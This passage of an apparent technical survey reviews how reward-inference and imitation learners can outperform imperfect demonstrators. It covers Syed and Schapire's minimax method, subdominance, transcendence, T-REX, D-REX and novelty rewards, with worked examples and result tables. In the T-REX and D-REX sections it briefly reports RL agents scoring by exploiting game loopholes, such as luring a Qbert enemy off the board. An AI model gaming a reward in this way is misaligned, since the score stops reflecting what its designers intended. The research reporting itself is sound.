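One way to measure it is to watch the demonstrator in tasks where the learner already knows the reward. If a player has agreed to play only for the win and still takes poisoned pawns, taking them is a mistake. The other explanations in the table of planners and rewards no longer apply, because the learner knows what the player wants.

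Suppose the learner sees the player with the 12-point bias in two positions where it knows the true winning probabilities. In both, a quiet move competes with an aggressive one. When the quiet move is 10 points better, the player chooses it 45% of the time, so the log-odds are −0.2. When it is 20 points better, the player chooses it 69% of the time, and the log-odds are 0.8. If the player overrates aggressive moves by a fixed amount b, then

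β(0.10 − b) = −0.2 and β(0.20 − b) = 0.8

which gives β = 10 and b = 0.12. Now the learner meets a new position whose values it doesn't know, and the player chooses the quiet move only 40% of the time. The log-odds are −0.41, so the player acts as if the quiet move were 4 points worse. After correcting for the bias, the learner infers that it is 8 points better and plays it. This learner overrules the player's most common choice, which the modal policy could never do.

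The calculation works because the learner assumed that the bias was a fixed bonus for aggressive moves and would be the same in the new position. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases without specifying their form. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, who considered this a promising first attempt, the method used a flexible planner with many parameters and relied on two kinds of assumption. One was that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational, so the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour. The other was that the learner can train the planner on examples with known rewards. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge about them.

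Supervised reward inference trains a model on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward that produced it, so that the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without a separate planner. The examples can include any kind of mistake, and nobody has to describe the mistakes in advance. But someone has to supply the rewards for the training examples, and the method assumes that people err in the same way when their rewards are unknown. That assumption is plausible if both sets of tasks are chess positions, but much less plausible if a model trained on chess has to infer what people want from a city, where Christiano's doubts about simple error models are strongest.

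Kosoy's measure of agency does not require known rewards, and it penalises contrived goals for their length. Suppose the goal of winning takes 500 bits to describe, and the shortest program that wins as often as the player takes 3,000 bits. Winning then scores the difference, 2,500. The goal of losing also takes about 500 bits, but a program that resigns immediately loses more often than the player does and might take only 100 bits, so losing would score about −400.

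The measure therefore rejects the contrived goals and the reversed one, which a plain preference for simplicity fails to do. It does so because it selects the goal that the demonstrator's abilities serve best. This is itself a normative assumption, though a natural one, since a person's skills usually serve their goals.

It is less clear that the measure can separate a goal from a consistent bias. A goal that puts taking undefended pawns first and winning second might take 520 bits to describe, only 20 more than winning alone. To achieve this goal as well as the player does, a program has to win as often as the player while taking every poisoned pawn. It must make up for the lost material by playing better elsewhere, so it could well need more than 3,000 bits. If it needed 3,200, this goal would score 2,680, more than the goal of winning. The learner would then keep taking poisoned pawns,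 even if it had the player's complete policy.

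## Can a learner do better without settling which utility is right?

Kosoy's measure and the methods that learn biases are all meant to separate the demonstrator's goal from its errors. Christiano shares a common view in the alignment literature that a learner has to understand a demonstrator's mistakes to outperform it.

A learner may be able to outperform a demonstrator without a theory of the demonstrator's mistakes, because people may be better at judging results than at producing them. For example, a program that evaluated chess positions exactly as an amateur does, but searched further ahead, could beat the amateur. However, the program would need the amateur's evaluations, which a record of moves doesn't contain.

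A learner with only demonstrations can still try to average out the errors, or it can look for a policy that beats the demonstrator under every utility function the demonstrator might have.

### Averaging out noise

Psychologists found a simple case of this long before machine learning researchers studied the question. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg analysed the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test scores. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements, then used the formula in place of the clinician. The formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although Goldberg had fitted them to the judgements, not the true diagnoses. Psychologists call this judgemental bootstrapping.

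It works because a formula always gives the same answer to the same scores, and a clinician doesn't. Let R be the correlation between the formula's output and the expert's judgements, and m the correlation between the formula's output and the truth. Let v be the correlation between the truth and whatever part of the judgements the formula leaves out. The expert's own correlation with the truth is then

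Rm + v√(1 − R²)

If R is 0.8, m is 0.3, and the part left out is pure noise, the expert scores 0.24 and the formula scores 0.30. The expert matches the formula only if v reaches 0.1, a third of m.

In 1981 Colin Camerer worked out general conditions for bootstrapping to succeed, and concluded that it should improve judgements slightly in almost any realistic task. It fails when the formula leaves out real insight, such as something a patient said that doesn't show up in the scores. The formula also keeps every consistent error, so if a clinician always gives one score too much weight, the formula will too.

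Copying many people at once can remove some consistent errors too, as long as different people make different ones. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define "transcendence" as a model outperforming every expert who contributed to its training data. They prove that an exact copy can't do this. With unlimited data it reproduces the average of the experts' behaviour, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.

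The copy can do better if it favours its most probable choices. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so, and near zero the copy always takes the most probable option. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always taking the most probable option does better, on average, than the best expert.

In a hypothetical group of three chess players, each plays a different phase of the game perfectly and chooses at random among ten moves in the other two. If the phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 40% of the time, and so does an exact copy of the group. But in every phase, the best move has 40% of the group's combined probability, while each of the other nine has less than 7%. A low-temperature copy therefore always plays the best move.

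If those two players took the poisoned pawn instead of guessing, that move would have two-thirds of the probability and the copy would choose it every time. The copy can work without information about which moves are mistakes, but the best move has to be more popular than any particular mistake. This is Christiano's modal policy applied to a crowd, and it relies on much the same condition as the majority-of-three example.

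To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on text records of online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players below some maximum rating, and gave none of them the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder.

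The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, so the gain fell from about 500 points to about 200 and then to nothing as the players improved. Players rated 1500 still have much room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to a lack of diversity in the data. Stronger players may make fewer idiosyncratic errors that can be averaged out, and they may share more of the errors that remain.

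The theory also assumes that every player has a policy for every position in the data. In real chess, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so the model has to combine what different players did in similar positions rather than count the moves they chose in the same position.

### Teachers who want slightly different things

People can also differ in what they value. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study teachers who make no mistakes in pursuing their own rewards, but whose reward weights are the shared true weights plus a little random noise. The learner tries to do well by the true weights.

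Methods that match the teachers' average features, including Abbeel and Ng's and maximum-entropy IRL, do about as well as following a teacher chosen at random. If the noise in each of d weights is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average teacher falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times dσ, and adding teachers doesn't reduce this shortfall.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner can't do better, even with infinitely many teachers and infinitely long records. Their counterexample has three options. One is a compromise with a moderate amount of two good features, and each of the others has a lot of one feature and a slightly negative amount of the other. The compromise is best by the true weights, but noise leads some teachers to prefer one extreme or the other. They adjust the options until exactly a third of the teachers choose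 each. They then add two more features and construct a different set of true weights that gives the same three-way split but makes another option best, so the learner can't tell the two cases apart.

In less symmetrical cases the split does reveal the best option, sometimes even when it isn't the most popular. In one simulation, the compromise was worth 2 by the true weights and each extreme was worth 2 − δ. When δ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, fewer than a quarter of teachers choose the compromise, so a vote among 500 teachers almost always picks an extreme. Noothigattu and colleagues' method searches for true weights that would produce the observed split once noise is added. It found the compromise essentially every time, except when the options were almost equally good or the noise was very large.

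This learner beats the popular vote because it has an exact model of the teachers' errors, in which noise affects their values, not their actions, and follows a bell curve of known width. Here the view that a learner must understand mistakes is right. Voting can work under a much weaker assumption, but it fails when the best option is unpopular.

### Beating the demonstrator under every candidate utility

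Another approach makes no assumption about errors and starts from a weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the demonstrator's average features. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire point out that the method guarantees performance close to the demonstrator's, so if the demonstrator does badly, the learner will do almost as badly.

Christiano makes the same point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He notes that Abbeel and Ng's learner never outperforms the expert, and that it reproduces every quirk the features can measure. Matching can even hurt a learner that lacks some of the expert's abilities. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The method may then reward the learner for trying to collect stars, because collecting them distinguishes the person from the learner.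 The learner could then end up with few points, even if it could have scored as well as the person in other ways.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy π, and an opponent then chooses the reward weights w that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_D)]

where μ(π) lists a policy's discounted feature totals and π_D is the demonstrator's policy. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. So the learner has to know in advance which direction is good for each feature, but not how much each one matters.

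Suppose a delivery driver's trips score 5 for safety and 4 for speed, where higher is better. The learner can drive cautiously, which scores 9 for safety and 3 for speed, or fast, which scores 3 for safety and 9 for speed. It can also mix the two by choosing one at random before each trip. The last three columns of the table show each policy's utility minus the driver's.

| Policy | Safety | Speed | Only safety matters | Both matter equally | Only speed matters |
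|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the driver | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive cautiously | 9 | 3 | +4 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Drive fast | 3 | 9 | −2 | +1.5 | +5 |
| Drive cautiously on 7 trips in 12 | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The mixture beats the driver by 1.5 under every set of weights, so v* is at least 1.5. It can't be higher, because the learner can't gain more than 1.5 if both features matter equally. A learner that guessed the weights and optimised for them might gain 5, but it might lose 2. The guarantee is for the average over many trips, so a single trip could still be slower or less safe than the driver's.

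The value v* is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the learner does as well as if it could see the weights before choosing, and for known weights there is always a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations and computation, their learner's reward is at least

the demonstrator's reward + v* − ε

for any permitted error ε. If v* is zero, this is only a promise to match the demonstrator, to within ε. If v* is greater than ε, it is a promise to exceed it.

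To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight from the features where that policy does well compared with the demonstrator to those where it does badly. The finished learner picks one of these policies at random at the start of each run. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations both grow only logarithmically with the number of features.

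v* can never exceed the suboptimality gap, and it may be much smaller. If the driver instead scored 7 for safety and 5 for speed, no mixture would score higher on both, so v* would be zero. If that driver cares only about speed, though, driving fast would add 4 points. Syed and Schapire's method can remove waste, meaning behaviour that is worse than some alternative under every candidate utility. It cannot correct a demonstrator who makes the wrong trade-off, because it doesn't know which trade-off is right. For the chess player who takes poisoned pawns, if both wins and captured pawns count as good, the learner has to win more games without capturing fewer pawns.

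The guaranteed gain comes from knowing the signs of the features. A researcher who doesn't know whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. The method still works, but increasing one decreases the other, so v* is always zero and the learner can only match the demonstrator. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that formulas with random weights but the right signs predicted about as well as formulas fitted to experts' judgements. Much of the benefit of bootstrapping may therefore come from knowing whether each score should count for or against.

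Syed and Schapire's method can also run without a demonstrator, by maximising the worst-case reward. In the driving example this gives an even mixture of cautious and fast trips, which scores 6 on each feature and so also beats the driver on both. The demonstrations change the mixture only slightly. They mainly provide a baseline, which ensures that the learner doesn't give up something the demonstrator was already doing well. This worst-case reasoning resembles the pessimism of the earlier section, except that the uncertainty is about values and more data may not reduce it.

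A learner can outperform a demonstrator without understanding its mistakes, but it needs some knowledge of the demonstrator's values that it did not get from the behaviour, and that knowledge can be wrong. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens by 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in any state, the same penalty as in Brown and colleagues' theorem. For example, a passenger who hates sharp braking might prefer the original driver if braking is not one of the features. Noothigattu and colleagues also point out that the method doesn't suit a group in which some people like a feature and others dislike it.

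### Beating every demonstration

Syed and Schapire compare the learner with the average demonstration, which is a low standard if many demonstrations are poor. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) try to beat each demonstration separately. Their standard, which Shah and colleagues later adopted, is to match or beat a demonstration on every cost.

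No single behaviour may beat every demonstration in this way, so the learner minimises how far it falls short, which Ziebart and colleagues call subdominance. For one cost and one demonstration, subdominance is the larger of zero and

α × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1

where α sets the margin by which the learner should win. With α at 0.5, the margin is 2. A learner whose cost is 6 then has a subdominance of 0 against a demonstration that cost 10, 0.5 against one that cost 7, and 1.5 against one that cost 5.

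A sloppy demonstration is easy to beat by the full margin on every cost, so the learner ignores it. Maximum-entropy IRL, by contrast, has to explain every demonstration, including the bad ones, and Ziebart and colleagues argue that this makes it especially sensitive to poor outliers. Like maximum-entropy IRL, their learner fits cost weights and plans with them, but it adjusts the weights until the resulting behaviour beats as many of the demonstrations as possible. The weights need not be the ones the demonstrators had in mind.

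The experiment used recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to a circular target 300 times. The six costs were sums of squared distance, speed and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and across it. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 200 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. The subdominance learner matched or beat 78% of the test demonstrations on all six costs at once, which they call 78% superhuman. A learner that inferred costs with maximum-entropy IRL and then optimised them reached 50%.

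Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data helped the maximum-entropy learner, but only up to 72%. The same cleaning gradually hurt the subdominance learner, because it removed demonstrations that resembled some in the test set. Once the researchers removed 70% or more, the maximum-entropy learner was ahead. When they cleaned the test data the same way, the subdominance learner led at every level.

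"Superhuman" here depends on which costs are counted. A computer has no unsteady hand, so it can move in an almost straight line and easily beat everyone on the three costs measured across the line. It was harder to beat people on speed and distance along the line. The maximum-entropy learner's 50% means that, compared with half of the demonstrations, it was worse on at least one cost, but not necessarily worse overall. People who cared little about that cost might still have preferred it.

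Shah and colleagues' 2025 extension draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, a beginner may be content to land a spacecraft slowly and jerkily as long as it doesn't crash. Shah and colleagues want the learner's behaviour to be acceptable to the demonstrator, without working out what the demonstrator's standard is. They drop the cost weights and use subdominance directly as the training signal for reinforcement learning. They can also apply it to short segments, so the learner benefits from the good parts of a poor demonstration.

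With demonstrations from partly trained programs, most versions of the method beat the average demonstration in all five simulated tasks. In a pole-balancing task, every version scored between 197 and 200, compared with 116 for the demonstrations. In a walking task, the versions scored between 1,446 and 2,592, compared with 891 for the demonstrations.

Human demonstrations were much harder to learn from. People playing a lunar-landing game averaged 173 points. One of the five versions of the method averaged 193, a small margin given that individual demonstrations had a standard deviation of 118. The other four averaged between −487 and 6. Five runs of older methods, including behavioural cloning and T-REX, also scored far below the players.

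The landing game also shows that a learner can do well on acceptability and badly on utility, or the reverse. With the program's demonstrations, one version learned its own list of costs from comparisons between demonstrations. Judged by the researchers' original list, it matched or beat a demonstration on every cost 2.24 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration would, the best result of any method. But its average game score was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. This is possible because the list covers position, speed, tilt and engine use, while the game also awards points for landing safely. An older method, which trains the learner to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, almost never beat a demonstration on every cost but averaged 256 points.

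### Learning from correct answers

Lists of good and bad features work for driving or landing, but nobody has such a list for mathematical proofs. A question may have millions of correct answers that differ in approach and wording. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* argues that describing what makes an answer correct is easier than modelling how a particular student writes. Most theory of behavioural cloning assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set. The paper instead assumes that the true reward belongs to a small known set, and it lets the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

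The learner starts by giving each candidate reward function a weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer whose accepting candidates have the largest total weight, and then sees one correct answer from the demonstrator. It sets the weight of every candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero. It also doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own, even though it hasn't been told whether its own answer was wrong.

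This limits the number of mistakes to log₂N for N candidates. The total weight starts at N and never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the doubling adds no more than the elimination removes. Each real mistake doubles the weight of the true reward function, so after M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A simpler rule, which takes a majority vote of the candidates that are still possible, can make nearly half a million mistakes in the worst case.

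The learner can do well without ever discovering which reward function is true, because it hedges across all the candidates. The paper argues that this can succeed where recovering the reward, or copying the demonstrator's choices, is impossible. However, a realistic set of candidates is enormous. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the limit on mistakes would be 32 million, and a direct implementation would have to store a weight for every setting.

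If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner can't eliminate a candidate for rejecting one answer, so it adjusts the weights more gently. With m demonstrations, its reward then falls below the demonstrator's by at most an amount on the order of

√(Δ log N / m) + (log N) / m

where Δ is an upper limit on the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. For a perfect demonstrator only the second term remains, and twice as many demonstrations halve the error. For an imperfect one, halving the error can take four times as many. So the worse the demonstrator, the more data the learner may need to be sure of matching it, even though there is more room to do better.

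These results guarantee only that the learner will nearly match the demonstrator, though it might do better. More data brings the guaranteed level closer to the demonstrator's own, but not above it. Syed and Schapire's theorem suggests what a stronger guarantee would require. The paper shows that its setting is a special case of theirs if each candidate reward function is treated as a feature. Their v* is then the largest gain over the demonstrator that any single policy can achieve under every candidate at once. If the candidates disagree sharply about which answers are correct, v* will often be zero.

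Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, let the learner give several answers and score it by the best of them. In their simplest example, a question has two possible answers, and an imperfect demonstrator gives the right one, say, 52% of the time. A learner that can give only one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to tell reliably which answer is more common. A learner that can give two answers returns both, so it is always right and exceeds the demonstrator by 48 percentage points without learning anything.

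When there are more possible answers, the learner needs demonstrations, but far fewer than before. For an arbitrary demonstrator, the number needed to match it to within ε grows as 1/ε² if the learner gives one answer and as 1/ε if it gives two or more. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, with probability at least 95%, a learner with 1,000 candidate reward functions and 1,000 demonstrations falls at most 0.04 below the demonstrator if it gives two answers, and at most 0.02 below if it gives ten. These limits apply to a single true reward function. If the learner has to match the demonstrator under every candidate at once, the 1/ε rate still holds, but giving more than two answers may not help further.

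The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of the learner's several answers against the demonstrator's only one. As with Kosoy's proposals, the learner has an advantage that the demonstrator lacks, in this case a checker that can recognise the best answer. For a formal proof or a program, the checker can be a computer that verifies the proof or runs the program against tests. For an essay or a business plan, the checker would need the utility function that the learner avoided inferring. Chakraborty and Ma leave open what effect an imperfect checker would have.

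## Have learners outperformed their demonstrators in experiments?

To test whether a learner outperforms its demonstrator, researchers need a utility function that they know and the learner doesn't. Most use video games and simulated robots, where they can judge the learner by a score they hide from it during training. The demonstrators are usually programs the researchers trained on the same score but stopped training early, so their aims are known and they perform poorly. Learners have often beaten the best demonstration in these tests, but they have rarely done so using demonstrations alone.

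### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The first large gains came from T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary IRL rarely outperforms a demonstrator by much because it looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. T-REX instead looks for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

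A neural network assigns a reward to each screen of a game, and R̂(τ) is the total for a recording τ. The network learns to predict the ranking with the rule

P(τ₂ ranks above τ₁) = exp R̂(τ₂) / (exp R̂(τ₁) + exp R̂(τ₂))

which is Boltzmann-rational choice applied to whole recordings. A reinforcement learner then maximises the learned reward.

Suppose three recordings of Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, end with 5, 10 and 20 bricks destroyed, and are ranked from worst to best in that order. A reward that rises with the number of bricks destroyed explains the ranking, and it is also higher for 100 bricks than for anything in the recordings. Similarly, in Space Invaders, the screen that the network rated highest had no aliens left, although no demonstration had cleared them all.

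For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 recordings of an agent at different points in its training and ranked them by true score. They masked the on-screen score and did not give the learner the agent's button presses. In a second test, crowd workers ranked the same recordings by watching pairs of them.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people |
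|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With rankings by score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored nothing in the other, Hero, a maze game with several objectives. A learner that cloned the behaviour in the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in all eight. With the crowd workers' rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games. The workers' judgements matched the true scores for 59% to 88% of pairs. Agreement was lowest for Enduro, a racing game in which T-REX then failed completely.

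The ranking adds a little feedback. Twelve recordings can be ordered in 12! ways, so a complete ranking contains at most 29 bits of information. But those bits are about which behaviour the demonstrator would rather have more of, which the demonstrations leave open.

Some of the gains had other causes. In Qbert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true score when play was good, yet the learner scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The learner had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long, close games.

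The way T-REX chose clips to compare may have contributed. When it compared short clips from two recordings, the clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues say this encourages rewards that increase as a game progresses. That suits games in which better players get further, but it might also favour long games of Pong.

The scores in the table are the best of three training runs. A learner without access to the true score could not have known which run to keep.

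The same researchers also tried T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by score. It beat the best of 12 recordings in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000, against 4,210 for the best recording. In Ms Pacman it scored 551, below the novices' average of 818, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, against the novices' average of 1,275. Like Hero, both games involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

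### Rankings made from noise

Brown and colleagues published D-REX with their theorem on when a learner is sure to outperform its demonstrator. D-REX produces its own rankings by cloning the demonstrator, replacing a varying share of the clone's actions with random ones, and assuming that more randomness means worse play. The researchers gave it ten unranked recordings of each Atari game. The clone then played each game 20 times at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, and D-REX passed the resulting 100 ranked recordings per game to T-REX.

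The learned reward favours whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases and penalises whatever becomes more common. In a driving game, for instance, noise makes crashes more common, so they get a low reward. The colour of the sky doesn't change, so it gets no weight.

The researchers also tested D-REX on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, with 1,000 steps of demonstration for each.

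| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 248 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 |
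| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. These results are again from the best of three runs, and the Qbert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Qbert, D-REX improved on the best Atari demonstrations by 39% on average. In Pong, it scored 18 points lower than the clone it started from.

Many Atari games reward survival, so the learner might have scored well simply because its learned reward favored staying alive. To check this, the researchers trained another agent that received one point for every step it survived. D-REX outscored that agent in every game except Pong, so the learned reward usually captured more than survival.

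The hopper is weaker evidence for reward inference, because a learner can outperform the demonstrator there without extrapolating a reward from rankings. GAIL, which trains a learner to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, scored 2,700 on the hopper, more than D-REX. GAIL also hopped further than the best demonstration in all of the T-REX paper's tests with this robot.

D-REX needs no human feedback because, like Milli and colleagues' robot, it assumes that the demonstrator acts better than chance. But if a chess player always takes poisoned pawns, D-REX's clone of the player does too, and adding noise makes the clone take them less often. D-REX would therefore learn a reward that favors taking them.

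### Rewarding novelty

A more recent method got larger gains from much less data. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded an expert program playing six Atari games until it first lost a life, then gave the learner only 10% of each recording. The learner beat the expert's average score in all six games, and on average scored 5.33 times as much. The paper does not compare the learner's scores with the expert's best game.

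The learner's reward has three parts. An imitation reward is high when its behaviour resembles the recording. A curiosity reward is high when what happens next differs from the prediction of a model trained on the recording. An exploration bonus is high when the learner reaches situations unlike those in its own recent play. Zhao and colleagues tested several combinations.

| Reward | Average score, as a multiple of the expert's | Games in which it beat the expert |
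|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Almost all of the gain came from curiosity. Every combination that included it scored at least 3.5 times as much as the expert, and neither combination without it matched the expert on average. The imitation reward, the part that might reveal what the expert wants, raised the average from 4.71 to 5.33 when added to the other two rewards, but lowered it when added to curiosity alone.

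The method's objective shows why. In the version that the researchers analyse mathematically, the learner minimises

J(π_E | r) − J(π | r) − λ × novelty(π)

where π_E is the expert's policy and r is whichever reward function makes the learner look worst. If λ is zero, the learner can do no better than copy the expert. Any reason to depart from the expert's behaviour therefore comes from the novelty term. The paper proves that a theoretical version of the algorithm approaches the best policy for this objective, but that policy need not have a high true score.

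Novelty and score often go together in video games, because a player who survives and advances sees new screens. In chess, a learner that sought unfamiliar positions might give away its queen to reach them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a task suited to seeking novelty, and that its gains come partly from this fit and not just from understanding the expert's intentions. On four simulated robot tasks, the method's advantage over other imitation methods was smaller than in the games.

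The results also varied widely between runs. In StarGunner, the learner averaged 25,361 points and the expert 22,495. The standard deviation across ten runs was 38,557, so the 2,866-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Adding the true reward

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give the learner the true reward as well as demonstrations. The demonstrations show what happened but not which actions the expert took, so the learner infers each action from the most similar event in its own experience. It then learns from both the expert and its own results, and gives the expert less weight once its own actions seem better.

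The tests used simplified Atari games. The demonstrators were several programs whose training the researchers stopped at a chosen mediocre score, which was 95 points in Space Invaders. With 100,000 recorded steps, the learner reached 186 points. The demonstrators' influence on the learner rose for the first 1.5 million steps of training, stayed level for another million, then fell almost to zero by the end. Three methods that learned from the recordings without the true reward did not outscore the demonstrators in any of the three games tested.

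This learner did not have to infer a utility function, so its success doesn't show whether inferred utilities are good enough to optimise. The demonstrations helped it learn faster. In four of the five games, it scored 24% to 130% more than an agent that trained for the same time on the reward alone. In the fifth, Freeway, good play was easy to discover and the demonstrations made little difference.

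Even a learner given the true reward may not outperform a strong demonstrator within a fixed amount of training. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues note that an earlier method given both demonstrations and true scores beat the best demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games.

### Robots that can do more than their teachers

Kosoy's first remedy for superimitation was to give the learner actions that the demonstrator lacks. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of this in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. A person controlling a robot arm with a gamepad could move it along only one axis at a time, while the robot could move along several at once.

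The method assumes that the task is to reach a goal, and that the demonstrations show how close each situation is to it. A situation k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. The robot receives a reward whenever this value rises. Because the value depends on the situation, not the action, the robot can get the same reward by moving in ways the demonstrator couldn't.

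The robot also needs values for places that appear in no demonstration. Suppose δ is 0.95, and the robot leaves the teacher's path 20 steps from the goal, where the value is 0.36. Four steps later it rejoins the path 10 steps from the goal, where the value is 0.60. The method fills in the values in between, so the midpoint of the shortcut gets 0.46. It does this only between situations whose values the network predicts confidently.

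In a simple grid, the teacher could move only horizontally and vertically, and its single demonstration took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the shortest possible path of 24. The other methods averaged more than 32. In a maze, the robot could accelerate ten times as hard as the teacher. It averaged 103 steps after seeing 800 demonstrations that averaged 264.

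For the robot arm, the researchers collected 550 demonstrations in simulation and then tested the learned policy on real hardware. The arm picked up a cube in 12 seconds, while a policy cloned from the human operator took 100. The paper does not compare either time with the best single demonstration.

Most of these gains came from the robot's greater physical ability. In the maze, an older method that also rewards progress towards the goal averaged 113 steps, so the new way of filling in values accounts for only about ten steps of the improvement. When the teacher and the robot had the same actions, the new method roughly matched older ones.

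The method assumes that faster is better, so the learner did not have to infer it. A person might move a robot slowly because the controls are clumsy or because they are afraid of breaking something. Li and colleagues list hardware safety among the reasons demonstrators hold back, but their main score measures only the time taken to finish. A demonstrator who wanted the robot to move gently might prefer the slow clone.

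### Demonstrators with different skills

When several demonstrators differ in skill, a learner can outperform all of them by combining what each does well. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's record as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour in unknown proportions. They train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and use its predictions to infer which actions are optimal.

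Suppose two drivers provide equal amounts of data, and 90% of the first driver's actions are optimal but only 10% of the second's are. Then 90% of the optimal actions come from the first driver and 90% of the suboptimal ones come from the second, so an action that looks typical of the first driver is probably good.

But the record would look the same if the second driver were the good one, so the method has to ask an expert about at least one example to learn which group of actions is optimal. The same kind of ambiguity can lead Mindermann and Armstrong's learner to confuse a person's values with their exact opposite. With this method, a single answer can resolve the ambiguity because the model allows only two groups.

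Pan and colleagues tested a learner on simulated robots, using one set of demonstrators whose share of optimal behaviour ranged from 10% to 90% and another whose share ranged from 5% to 15%. In both cases, the learner did about as well as methods trained on the optimal demonstrations alone. It filters out bad behaviour and doesn't extrapolate, since the optimal actions are already in the data.

Kim and colleagues tested their method, which looks for rewards that fit every demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality, on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator provided 100 recordings and, in one version, knew a single shortcut. The researchers measured how suboptimal the truly optimal policy looked under the inferred reward. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, although no individual demonstrator was better. The error of maximum-entropy IRL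 fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

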